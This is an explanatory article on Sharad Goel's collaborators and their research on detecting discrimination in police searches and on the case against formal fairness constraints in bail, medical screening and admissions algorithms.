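# Sharad Goel's students and collaborators and their approach to algorithmic fairness

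## Who the collaborators are and the statistical problem they began with

Sharad Goel is a professor of public policy at Harvard who uses statistics and computer science to study discrimination and the design of public decisions. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, he earned a doctorate in applied mathematics at Cornell and taught at Stanford before moving to Harvard. Since the mid-2010s he has worked with a recurring set of students and co-authors on two related questions: how to tell whether police officers, lenders or judges discriminate, and how to build algorithms that treat people fairly. In algorithmic fairness, the field that studies the second question, the group is best known for arguing that mathematical rules of fairness can harm the people they are meant to protect. "Goel school" is an informal label for the group.

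Much of the work has come from the Computational Policy Lab, a research and engineering group that Goel founded at Stanford and now co-directs at Harvard with Alex Chohlas-Wood. Its members include academics, engineers, and a data journalist.

Only some of the collaborators were Goel's students. Simoiu names him as adviser on a personal page at Stanford, and Gradient Flow, which published an interview with Goel and Sam Corbett-Davies, describes Corbett-Davies as Goel's student. Emma Pierson's adviser was Jure Leskovec, a Stanford computer scientist. Hamed Nilforoshan did research in the Stanford Network Analysis Project, which Leskovec leads, according to a profile by Knight-Hennessy Scholars. The profile doesn't name an adviser, and the lab's page doesn't name one for Johann Gaebler or Chohlas-Wood.

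| Collaborator | Tie to Goel | Chief joint work |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Corbett-Davies | Doctoral student | Threshold test; critique of fairness constraints |
| Camelia Simoiu | Doctoral student | Threshold test; national study of police stops |
| Jongbin Jung | Co-author | Measuring disparate impact |
| Johann Gaebler | Lab member, doctoral student at Harvard | Causal framework; robust outcome test |
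| Alex Chohlas-Wood | Co-director of the lab, Stanford doctorate | Hiding race from prosecutors |
| Emma Pierson | Co-author, student of Leskovec | Faster threshold test; national study of police stops |
| Hamed Nilforoshan | Co-author, Stanford doctoral student | Critique of fairness constraints |
| Ravi Shroff | Faculty co-author, New York University | National study of police stops; causal framework |
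| Julian Nyarko | Faculty co-author, Stanford Law School | Hiding race from prosecutors |

### One rule, different averages

A risk score uses known facts about a person to estimate the probability of some outcome, such as carrying contraband or missing a court date. It may come from a computer model or an officer's private judgment. Under a threshold rule, decision-makers take an action for everyone whose risk score is above one fixed level, whatever their demographic group. In the early work on policing by Goel and his collaborators, discrimination means officers use different thresholds for different races, so that they search people of one race on weaker evidence than people of another.

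Police records show how often officers search and how often they find something, but not the thresholds they apply, so researchers have to infer those. The benchmark test compares search rates after adjusting for the legitimate differences between groups that the researcher can measure. It can mislead when the groups also differ in ways the researcher can't measure, such as how nervous drivers looked. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test to get round this problem. It compares how often decisions succeed in each group. If searches of Black drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers seem to be searching Black drivers on thinner evidence.

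In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) use a small example to show how this can go wrong. Suppose there are two groups of 100 drivers, and police search every driver whose chance of carrying contraband exceeds 10%, regardless of race. In Group A, 80 drivers have a 1% chance and 20 have a 75% chance. In Group B, 80 drivers have a 1% chance and 20 have a 50% chance.

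Officers search 20 drivers in each group. They find contraband on 15 drivers in group A and 10 in group B, so their searches succeed 75% and 50% of the time. An analyst relying on the outcome test would conclude that police are biased against group B, even though officers in both cases searched drivers who were at least 10% likely to be carrying contraband.

Police also search innocent drivers in the two groups at different rates. They search five of about 84 in Group A, or about 6%, and ten of about 89 in Group B, or about 11%. Anyone who defined fairness as equal error rates would therefore also object to this rule, which is how a problem about police searches led to a debate about algorithms.

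The problem is called inframarginality. Average outcomes or error rates can differ between groups judged by the same threshold because the groups' risks are distributed differently. Becker's reasoning holds for the marginal driver, whom officers only just decide to search. But the records give an average over all searches, including those of drivers whose risk was far above the threshold, and they don't identify the marginal driver.

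### Estimating the threshold itself

Simoiu and colleagues proposed the threshold test as a repair. It is a statistical model that estimates the risk level at which officers act for each group, and it assumes a simple process behind each stop:

1. The officer sizes up the driver and arrives at a probability *p* of contraband. The model draws *p* from a curve (a beta distribution) specific to the driver's race and the police department.
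2. The officer searches if *p* reaches a threshold *t*, which also depends on race and department.
3. The search finds contraband with probability *p*.

The search rate is then the share of the curve above *t*, and the success rate is the average of *p* over that share. Nervousness, evasiveness and anything else only the officer saw contribute to the spread of the curve, so the researcher doesn't need a record of them.

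Each race in each department has two observed rates but three unknowns: the threshold, the curve's mean and its spread. Simoiu and colleagues illustrate this with two invented groups. Police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and 39% and 44% of those searches succeed. These rates are consistent with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would mean discrimination against red drivers. If risk varies more widely among blue drivers, the same rates are equally consistent with a blue threshold of 25%, which would mean discrimination against blue drivers.

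The model solves this by pooling information across departments. It treats the mean and the spread for each race in each department as the sum of a race term and a department term, on a transformed scale. With 100 departments and four racial groups, this reduces the number of unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. The model also assumes that departments resemble one another to some degree, which makes the estimates for small departments more stable.

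Simoiu and colleagues applied the threshold test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. The two older tests both pointed to bias against Black drivers in 57 departments, but in 42 they disagreed, with one pointing to bias against Black drivers and the other to bias against white drivers. The threshold test gave more uniform results, with an average search threshold of 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers.

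The two tests disagreed about Raleigh. Officers there searched Black drivers more often than white drivers (4% of stops against 2%) and also found contraband on them more often (16% of searches against 13%). The outcome test alone would indicate bias against white drivers. The threshold model suggested bias against Black drivers, because it estimated that officers searched them at a 6% chance of finding contraband, compared with 9% for white drivers. Under this model, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because a minority of those drivers were very likely to be carrying contraband. The records give this explanation some support, since stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to end in a search prompted by contraband in view. Simoiu and colleagues concede that it is hard to know for sure which test is right.

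Fitting the model took hours, so in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017) replaced the beta curves with a family they named discriminant distributions. They assume that people with and without weapons give off signals that follow two normal curves of equal width. The resulting distribution of risk depends on two numbers, the share of people carrying weapons and the distance between the curves, and search and success rates can be computed as areas under normal curves. On 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City, the new version ran more than 75 times faster. The speed matters because a test that depends so heavily on its assumptions needs dozens of reruns under different ones. The paper's nearly 100 runs would have taken about two months with the old method.

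### The national study of police stops

The group's largest body of evidence is the Stanford Open Policing Project, which Goel's lab ran with the data journalist Cheryl Phillips and colleagues at Stanford. According to its *Findings* page, the project began asking states for traffic-stop records in 2015 and has since standardized more than 200 million. The first version of the analysis, *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017), covered over 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. The final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020 and covered nearly 100 million stops, according to the Computational Policy Lab's *Open Policing Project* page. Those stops came from 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments between 2011 and 2018.

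City police stopped Black drivers at a yearly rate of 0.20 per resident, compared with 0.14 for white drivers. That difference alone proves little, since groups may differ in how much they drive and how well they obey traffic laws. To test for bias in the decision to stop a car, the researchers therefore used the "veil of darkness" method, which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway introduced in 2006. Officers can see a driver's race less easily after dark, so if they are singling out Black drivers, the Black share of stopped drivers should fall. Traffic also changes over the evening, so the method compares stops at the same clock time on days when it is light and days when it is dark. NYU's *Black drivers more likely to be stopped by police* reports that in Texas, about 25% of drivers stopped just before sunset were Black, compared with about 20% just after dusk.

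The most careful version used only the weeks around the start and end of daylight saving time, when the light at a given hour changes abruptly but the season hardly does. In those weeks, the odds that a stopped driver was Black were about 3% lower after dark for state patrols and about 4% lower for city police. These differences are far smaller than the raw gap in Texas, but their confidence intervals exclude zero by a wide margin. Street lamps probably shrink the estimates because they let officers see a driver's race at night. The estimates could also be too large if darkness changes how different groups drive.

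For searches, the researchers had good enough records from eight state patrols and six city departments. The averages were as follows.

| Agencies | Drivers | Search rate | Success rate | Inferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State patrols | White | 1.9% | 32.0% | 20.9% |
| | Black | 4.3% | 29.4% | 16.0% |
| | Hispanic | 4.1% | 24.3% | 13.9% |
| City police | White | 3.9% | 18.2% | 10.0% |
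| | Black | 9.5% | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| | Hispanic | 7.2% | 11.0% | 4.6% |

The study also looked at Colorado and Washington, which legalized recreational marijuana at the end of 2012. Searches then fell sharply for every group in those states, but not in twelve states that kept their bans. About a third fewer drivers in Colorado and Washington went through a search that found nothing. The gap in search thresholds between white and minority drivers remained.

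The values in the threshold column depend on the form of the model as well as on the data, so it is fair to question how far to trust them. Lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers might also have an innocent explanation if officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched them. In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan (2026) fitted standard threshold tests separately to daylight and darkness data and found that the inferred risk curves shifted between the two and the thresholds fluctuated arbitrarily. Yuan's alternative requires the risk curves to be the same in light and dark and lets the thresholds move in only one direction, so its greater stability depends on more assumptions.

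*Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* used recorded vehicle movements to study speeding enforcement in ten cities. It found disparities in many of them, but the disadvantaged group varied from city to city. Neighborhoods with a tenth of a city's residents accounted for 56% to 76% of its speeding stops, so a department's choice of where to patrol can produce a large disparity by itself.

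### People missing from the records

All the findings above about police searches describe drivers whom police had already stopped. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue that this can invalidate comparisons between Black and white drivers. If officers need less reason to stop a Black person than a white one, the white people in the records will tend to have given officers more reason to stop them.

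Suppose, for example, that officers see 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians in serious situations, and another 100 of each in trivial ones. They stop everybody in the serious situations but only the Black pedestrians in the trivial ones. They use force in 10% of serious stops and 1% of trivial ones, regardless of race. The records will show force in 10% of stops of white pedestrians (10 of 100) and 5.5% of stops of Black pedestrians (11 of 200). Police used force on more Black pedestrians than white ones, but a researcher with only the records would think they had treated Black pedestrians more leniently.

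Knox and colleagues argue that adding control variables often can't remove this bias. In New York City data for 2003 to 2013, a conventional analysis would attribute the handcuffing of about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people to racial bias. Their corrected estimate is about 56,000. The exact size should be treated with some caution, because Knox, Lowe and Mummolo later published a *Corrigendum* revisiting the figure for bias in stops that they had used in one table of use-of-force estimates.

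The objection applies more to some parts of the national study than to others. Knox and colleagues themselves write that before-and-after-dark designs greatly ease the problem if their assumptions hold. The search results are more vulnerable, at least as evidence of the total effect of a driver's race on the encounter, because they concern only the standard that officers applied after stopping someone.

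Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend that narrower kind of question. Their example is a prosecutor deciding whether to charge people whom police have arrested, perhaps for racist reasons. Two people perceive the suspect's race here, the officer and then the prosecutor. The arrest comes after the officer's perception but before the prosecutor's. One can therefore imagine changing the stated race in a finished police report and asking whether the prosecutor would have decided differently. Averaged over everyone arrested, the quantity of interest is

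E[*Y*(Black) − *Y*(white) | arrested],

where *Y* is 1 if the prosecutor charges the person and 0 if not. This is what an audit study would measure, meaning an experiment that changes only a signal of race, such as a name, and watches whether the decision changes.

Without an experiment, researchers can estimate this quantity from records of arrested people if two conditions hold. Gaebler and colleagues call the first subset ignorability: among arrested people whose recorded facts are alike, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if the person were perceived as Black or as white. The second is overlap, which requires that each kind of case include both Black and white suspects. Researchers can then compare the two groups' charging rates within each kind of case and average the differences. Under these conditions, bias in the arrests does not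 distort the estimate, but omitted variables can, as when the prosecutor saw a witness statement that the researcher did not.

They add that no starting point is free of selection. A study that begins with everyone police stopped misses bias in the stops, and one that begins with everyone police saw misses the decision about where to patrol. The point is good, and the prosecutor example works. But Gaebler and colleagues also grant that their framework works less well when one person makes both decisions, and they name police use of force as the hard case. Knox and colleagues had mainly written about that case, so their objection stands there. Traffic searches fall in between, because an officer's impression of a driver's race could change after the stop, for instance when the officer reads the name on the license.

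### A test with fewer assumptions

Where records are detailed enough, researchers can estimate each person's risk directly instead of inferring a curve. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), which Jung wrote with Goel and others, takes this approach. It also warns against controlling for too many variables. Lenders who practiced redlining refused loans by neighborhood to exclude minorities, so an analyst who controlled for neighborhood would find no discrimination.

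Few agencies keep records that good. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) asked how much one can learn from search rates and success rates alone. Their robust outcome test reports discrimination against a group only if police both search its members more often and find contraband on them less often. In the worked example with groups A and B, officers searched 20 drivers in each, so the test is correctly inconclusive.

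Gaebler and Goel prove that the test gives the right answer if, as risk rises, the share of people at that level who belong to a given group only rises or only falls. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property, and it implies that one group is riskier than the other throughout. Suppose the threshold for Black drivers is no lower than for white drivers. If Black drivers are the less risky group, police will search them no more often than white drivers. If they are the riskier group, searches of them will succeed at least as often as searches of white drivers. So if police search Black drivers more often and those searches succeed less often, the threshold for Black drivers must be lower.

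The condition held approximately in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions, and in simulations with those data the test almost never indicated discrimination against the wrong group. The condition fails in the second version of the red and blue example, where blue drivers' risks are so spread out that blue drivers predominate at both ends of the scale. In that case, the robust test would wrongly indicate discrimination against red drivers.

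Applied to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022, the robust test indicated discrimination in searches against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have indicated discrimination against white people, relative to Black people, in about a third of the agencies. The national study's averages for Black and Hispanic drivers also meet both requirements of the robust test, so the evidence of bias in those searches does not come only from the threshold model.

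Because the test is simple, it doesn't measure how large the discrimination is, and there may be real bias even when the result is inconclusive. It also can't establish motive. In the published version, Gaebler and Goel (2025) point out that a bank that misjudged one group's risk by honest mistake would also be applying a double standard by their definition.

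## Why the group rejects formal fairness constraints

A formal fairness constraint is a mathematical condition imposed on an algorithm and intended to make it fair, such as equal error rates across racial groups. Researchers proposed many of them after the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scored defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more than twice as likely as white people to have been labeled high risk. A 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required equal error rates from algorithms that inform pretrial release decisions.

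Goel and his collaborators developed their case against formal fairness constraints in a series of papers between 2017 and 2023. The case starts from inframarginality, a problem they had encountered when studying police searches. A single risk threshold tends to produce different rates for different groups, so equalizing those rates means treating people with the same risk differently.

### The price of equal rates in Broward County

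Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied the decision to detain or release a defendant before trial. Their co-authors were Goel, Avi Feller of the University of California, Berkeley, and Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago. They assumed that policymakers want to prevent violent crime but also care about the cost of locking people up. Let *Y* be 1 if a defendant would commit a violent crime when released, *d* be 1 if the judge detains the defendant, and *c* be the cost of one detention, measured in crimes prevented. The value of a policy is then

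E[*Yd*] − *c*E[*d*] = E[*d*(*p* − *c*)],

where *p* is the defendant's risk score for violent crime.

A single threshold is best because each detention adds *p* − *c* to the total on the right-hand side, which is positive if the defendant's risk is above *c* and negative if it is below. If preventing one violent crime justifies detaining five people, *c* is 0.2 and judges should detain everyone whose risk exceeds 20%. Race enters the formula only through its possible bearing on *p*.

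A policymaker who also insists on equal detention rates does best to detain the riskiest people in each group, up to the same percentage. Unless the groups' risks happen to line up, that means a different threshold for each race. The paper proves that the best policy with equal false positive rates also has race-specific thresholds. (The false positive rate here is the share detained among people who would not have committed a violent crime.)

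To see how much this matters, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own risk model, which didn't use race, and compared policies that all detained 30% of defendants.

| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
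| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" refers to people the single threshold would have released. The last column compares violent crime by released defendants with the level under that threshold.

The paper also reports a drawback of the single threshold, which would detain 40% of Black defendants but only 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Equal detention rates would bring both groups to 30%, so a smaller share of Black defendants would go to jail. The Broward figures are therefore evidence that requiring equal rates would reduce public safety and harm some low-risk white defendants. The group needed other cases to support the claim that the constraint harms Black defendants.

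### Two families of definitions

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel turned the argument about detention into a general critique. They argued that decision-makers should usually make the most accurate risk estimates possible, using race or gender when this improves accuracy, and then treat similarly risky people alike. A much longer version, written with Gaebler, Nilforoshan and Shroff (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler et al., 2023), sorts definitions of fairness into those that limit disparities between groups in decisions or errors and those that limit the influence of protected characteristics, such as race and gender, on decisions. The main definitions, applied to college admissions, are as follows.

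| Family | Definition | What it requires of the college |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on disparities | Demographic parity | It admits the same share of each racial group. |
| | Counterfactual equalized odds | Among applicants who would graduate if admitted, it admits the same share of each group. The same holds among those who would not graduate. |
| | Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in each group. |
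| Limits on influence | Blinding | It ignores race. |
| | Counterfactual fairness | Applicants would have the same chance of admission if their race had been different, even allowing for the effects of race on schooling and test scores. |
| | Path-specific fairness | The same, but only for chosen routes of influence, such as the route from race through schooling to test scores. |

The 2018 draft had treated calibration as a third kind of definition. Scores are calibrated if people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate, whatever their group. COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race. Among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white people and 61% of Black people reoffended. The group considers calibration desirable but too weak to guarantee fairness. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and a judge detains anyone with a risk score above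 30%. A dishonest designer could use criminal records to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but give every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores would be calibrated, but the judge would detain only Black defendants.

The 2023 version uses calibration mainly as a check on blinding. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a score that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men. A judge who treats women and men with the same score alike therefore applies a stricter standard to women.

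### Diabetes screening

The group's clearest example of harm from formal fairness constraints comes from medicine. In *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots, Goel and Nyarko used national health survey data on 18,000 adults to estimate who should take a blood test for diabetes. Testing takes time and money, and earlier medical research suggested that it is worthwhile for patients whose risk of diabetes is above 1.5%. Tests are not scarce, so screening one patient doesn't prevent another from being screened.

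A diabetes risk model that uses age and body mass index but not race gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%, which is too low for a screening recommendation, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. A 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5 gets a score of 1.9% and is recommended for screening, but only 1.3% of such patients have the disease. Overall, the model fails to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian patients who should expect to benefit from it, and recommends it for about 9% of white patients who should expect to be worse off for it.

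Including race corrects those errors but produces unequal screening rates. With a threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 93% of Asian, 90% of Hispanic, 88% of Black and 76% of white patients. They could instead screen the riskiest 85% of each group, but this would require thresholds of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Asian patients with a risk of 2% would then miss a test they should have, and white patients with a risk of 1.2% would take one they don't need.

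Requiring equal false negative rates has a similar effect. The false negative rate is the share of people with diabetes whom doctors don't screen. Under the common threshold, it is 1.7% for white patients and less than 0.1% for Asian patients. Lowering the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients would make the rate 0.7% for both groups, partly because doctors would miss more Asian patients who have diabetes.

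This case supports the claim, which the Broward data could not support. Equalizing rates applies the decision to fewer people in the higher-risk group. That gives members of the group some relief when the decision is detention, but they lose care when it is a useful medical test.

Counting misjudged patients overstates the harm from blinding, though. If screening breaks even at a risk of 1.5%, early treatment must be worth about 67 times the cost of a test. For a patient with a 2% risk, the expected benefit of a test is then about 1.3 times its cost, so missing the test means a net loss of about a third of that cost. Most patients affected by blinding are similarly close to the threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that the loss from blinding is sometimes smaller than one might expect. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues add that the loss may be worth accepting, because medical tools that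 use race could encourage false beliefs about inherent racial differences. They find it much harder to justify equal error rates by their consequences.

### College admissions and the causal definitions

In screening, nearly everyone agrees on what a good result is, but members of an admissions committee may disagree about how much to value diversity against academic preparation. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel (2022) argue that the popular causal definitions of fairness tend to produce policies that every member of the committee would reject.

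The argument depends on Pareto dominance. A policy is Pareto dominated if another available policy is better on at least one of the goals in question and worse on none. The theorem uses a stronger version, in which everyone strictly prefers the same alternative. In the admissions example, committee members value an applicant at

*u* = (probability of graduating if admitted) + *λ* × (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group, otherwise 0).

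Members may choose any *λ* from zero upward. With *λ* = 0.25, an applicant from the target group with a 50% chance of graduating is worth as much as an applicant outside that group with a 75% chance.

More generally, the theorem requires everyone to agree on whether admitting a given applicant would be beneficial and on how to rank applicants within the same group. They may disagree about how to compare applicants from different groups. Any policy that isn't dominated must therefore set a cutoff for each group and admit the applicants above it. If a college rejected a stronger applicant while admitting a weaker one from the same group, the whole committee would prefer to swap them.

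With two groups, there are two cutoffs to choose. Once one is chosen, the number of places determines the other. Counterfactual equalized odds requires the two groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, and together with the number of places, this fixes both cutoffs. But it also requires equal rates among applicants who would not graduate, and with no cutoff left to adjust, those rates could match only by coincidence.

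"Almost always" here means that the theorem fails only by coincidence. Describing a population by the share of people with each combination of characteristics and outcomes makes it a point in a space of possible populations. The exceptions to the theorem take up no volume in that space, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper, so a population drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero probability of being one. The proof extends this idea to infinitely many dimensions. Subject to some technical conditions, it covers counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness.

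Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the result with 100,000 simulated applicants. Those in the target group have had fewer educational opportunities on average, so they tend to be less prepared and have lower test scores. For each causal definition, the researchers calculated the best policy that satisfied it. Each time, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from the target group.

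Counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness did worst, because the college could satisfy them only by admitting every applicant with the same probability. If race had been different, the applicant with the highest chance of admission might have had any of the possible test scores, so both definitions require that this applicant's chance equal an average of the chances at all those scores in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every chance in it equals the maximum. The same reasoning applies to everyone else, so admissions become a lottery. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age but still not by test score.

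This result has exceptions. If a change of race would shift every applicant's score by exactly the same number of points, a college could satisfy the definition by setting two cutoffs that many points apart. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely, which seems right for test scores. Some versions of path-specific fairness compare broader sets of applicants instead of people with identical records. These versions don't force a lottery, although the theorem about dominance usually still applies.

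The theorem also does not cover every constraint. Demographic parity, equal false positive rates and counterfactual predictive parity each impose only one condition, so a college with two cutoffs can sometimes satisfy one of them with a policy that is not dominated. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say so in the 2023 version, but in the abstract they claim more broadly that both families "typically" lead to dominated policies. The case against demographic parity therefore has to rest on examples like diabetes screening, where people agree about the value of a decision.

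### Testing the premises

A critic can accept the proofs and still resist the conclusion by rejecting the theorems' premises. The 2017 paper, for instance, counts only immediate costs and benefits, so it leaves out any long-term effect of jailing one group more than another. It also treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally costly. If detention did more damage in some communities, the best policy could have different thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledged in 2018 that single thresholds don't suit every situation, and gave lending and education as examples. Risk scores can also be wrong because of label bias, where the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters.

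The admissions theorem also requires everyone to rank applicants within the same group the same way, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. If one committee member preferred high test scores and another preferred applicants who did well at poor schools, they would rank those applicants differently and the theorem would no longer apply. Wider disagreement also makes dominance rarer, because an alternative policy has to satisfy people with more varied preferences.

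The theorem also doesn't show that a causally fair policy is worse than the best lawful alternative. It allows any alternative that fills no more than the permitted number of places, including a policy with a separate cutoff for each race. In 2023 the US Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, so the policy everyone prefers might be illegal for an American college.

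The theorem also concerns exact equality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues maintain that the spirit of their critique extends to rules that allow small differences between groups. That is plausible where the groups' risks differ greatly, but the theorem's "almost always" claim doesn't extend to these rules, because undominated policies may satisfy them in more than a negligible share of possible populations.

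Researchers in causal fairness have continued to work on these conflicts. Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim studied them in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024), and *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) examines whether changing the data before training a model can avoid them. Such work could reduce the loss caused by a constraint or change how that loss is measured, but the theorem would still apply unless researchers rejected one of the premises above.

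The most direct empirical challenge concerns the size of the loss. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that models for several public programs could be made fairer with almost no loss of accuracy, which they present as a challenge to the common belief that the two goals necessarily conflict. This is compatible with the theorem, which establishes that a better policy exists but not how much better it is. But it weakens the practical case for avoiding constraints, since policymakers may reasonably accept a tiny loss for a rule that is easy to explain and check. The increases of 4% to 9% in Broward County come from a single place and one kind of decision, so they can't establish that the loss is usually large.

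A small loss of accuracy can hide a large change in who benefits. Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined a program that gives extra help to patients with complex medical needs, with places for about 1,000 of roughly 50,000 patients. Of the patients chosen as most likely to have high medical costs, 758 did have high costs and 205 were Black. Equalizing false negative rates reduced the number of high-cost patients by only about 1.5%, to 747, but reduced the number of Black patients to 113.

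The direction of that effect depends on the population. Among women aged 25 to 34 in the same data, Black patients were less likely to have high costs, and equalizing error rates enrolled more of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that they see no evident reason to choose the balance that equal error rates happen to produce. This is a good argument against defining fairness by the constraint, but a hospital could still use the constraint as a rough rule if it had checked the results.

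Some people would defend a fairness constraint whatever its results. They may think it wrong to judge a patient or defendant by race even when doing so improves the decision, and weighing the consequences cannot refute that view. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that this position is defensible, but they ask its supporters to acknowledge the harms, such as the diabetes tests that some Asian patients would miss.

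## What the group does instead: designing decisions around their results

Goel and his collaborators want designers to compare policies by their expected results, including how those results are distributed across groups, and choose the best one. This is harder for most public decisions than it was for diabetes screening. Officials may have to decide in minutes without a computer, they may disagree about what they want, and their records may not measure the outcome they care about.

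### Rules that judges can apply in their heads

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial or require bail, which many defendants can't afford. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, wanted a rule for this decision that a judge could apply mentally. The co-authors were Shroff, Goel and Daniel Goldstein of Microsoft Research. Their method has three steps:

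1. **Select.** The designer adds facts about the case to a model one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves its fit, and stops at a small number.
2. **Regress.** Using only those facts, the designer fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty that shrinks the weights and can reduce some to zero.
3. **Round.** The designer rescales the weights so that the largest has size *M*, for example 3, and rounds each to a whole number: *w* = round(*M* × *β* / largest |*β*|).

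A defendant's score is the sum of the weights that apply. Jung and colleagues tried this on 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large city, where the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant won't return to court. The best five features included unstable housing, which would count against poor defendants. After discussions with the prosecutor's office that supplied the data, the researchers kept only two features.

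| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21–30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31–50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or older | 0 | | |

In the version they examined most closely, the judge releases anyone with three points or fewer. A 40-year-old who has missed one court date scores 3 and is released, while a 25-year-old with the same record scores 4 and has to post bail.

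The judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that their rule would release 79%, with 13.0% of all defendants missing court. The rule performed almost identically to a random forest, a much more complex model that used all 64 available features. Part of the gain comes from the rule's consistency, since some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others only half.

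The method also did well on 21 public datasets, most of them unrelated to law. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. Rules with five features averaged 87%, compared with 92% for random forests. To explain why the loss is so small, Jung and colleagues treat simplification as random noise added to the full model's scores. If the scores and the noise follow normal curves,

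AUC(simple) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC(full)) / √(1 + *γ*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *γ* is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores within each outcome class. On the public datasets *γ* averaged 0.22. At that level, a full model with an AUC of 90% would fall only to about 88%.

The bail results are estimates from past cases and have not been tested in court. The researchers had to predict whether defendants whom judges held on bail would have returned if released. Their predictions will be too optimistic if judges noticed warning signs that the records omit. To see how much this could matter, they assumed a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved the odds of missing court. The estimated rate of missed dates typically moved by half a percentage point, and by about one point when they tripled the odds instead. The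 reduction from 13.3% to 13.0% is therefore too small to rely on. The larger finding, that judges could release many more people with about the same share missing court, is more reliable.

More recent evidence from Texas supports the point about consistency. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County. Small decision trees reproduced at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates, after the researchers excluded cases that no good tree could explain. But the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would usually be right too. The comparison of similar cases provides stronger evidence, since a magistrate decided similar cases the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

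The trees couldn't explain between 2% and 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. Manchanda and colleagues read a sample of these case files, and every one involved a data error, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but that was missing from the dataset. A fixed rule would go wrong in some of these cases unless judges could override it. Jung and colleagues accept overrides in exceptional cases, but warn that overrides can reduce accuracy.

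### Deciding what to maximize

The bail rule balances release against missed court dates but does not account for how either is distributed across groups. *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) adds this distribution to the objective. Its example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that wants to give some clients free rides to court. Clients who miss a court date may face arrest and jail.

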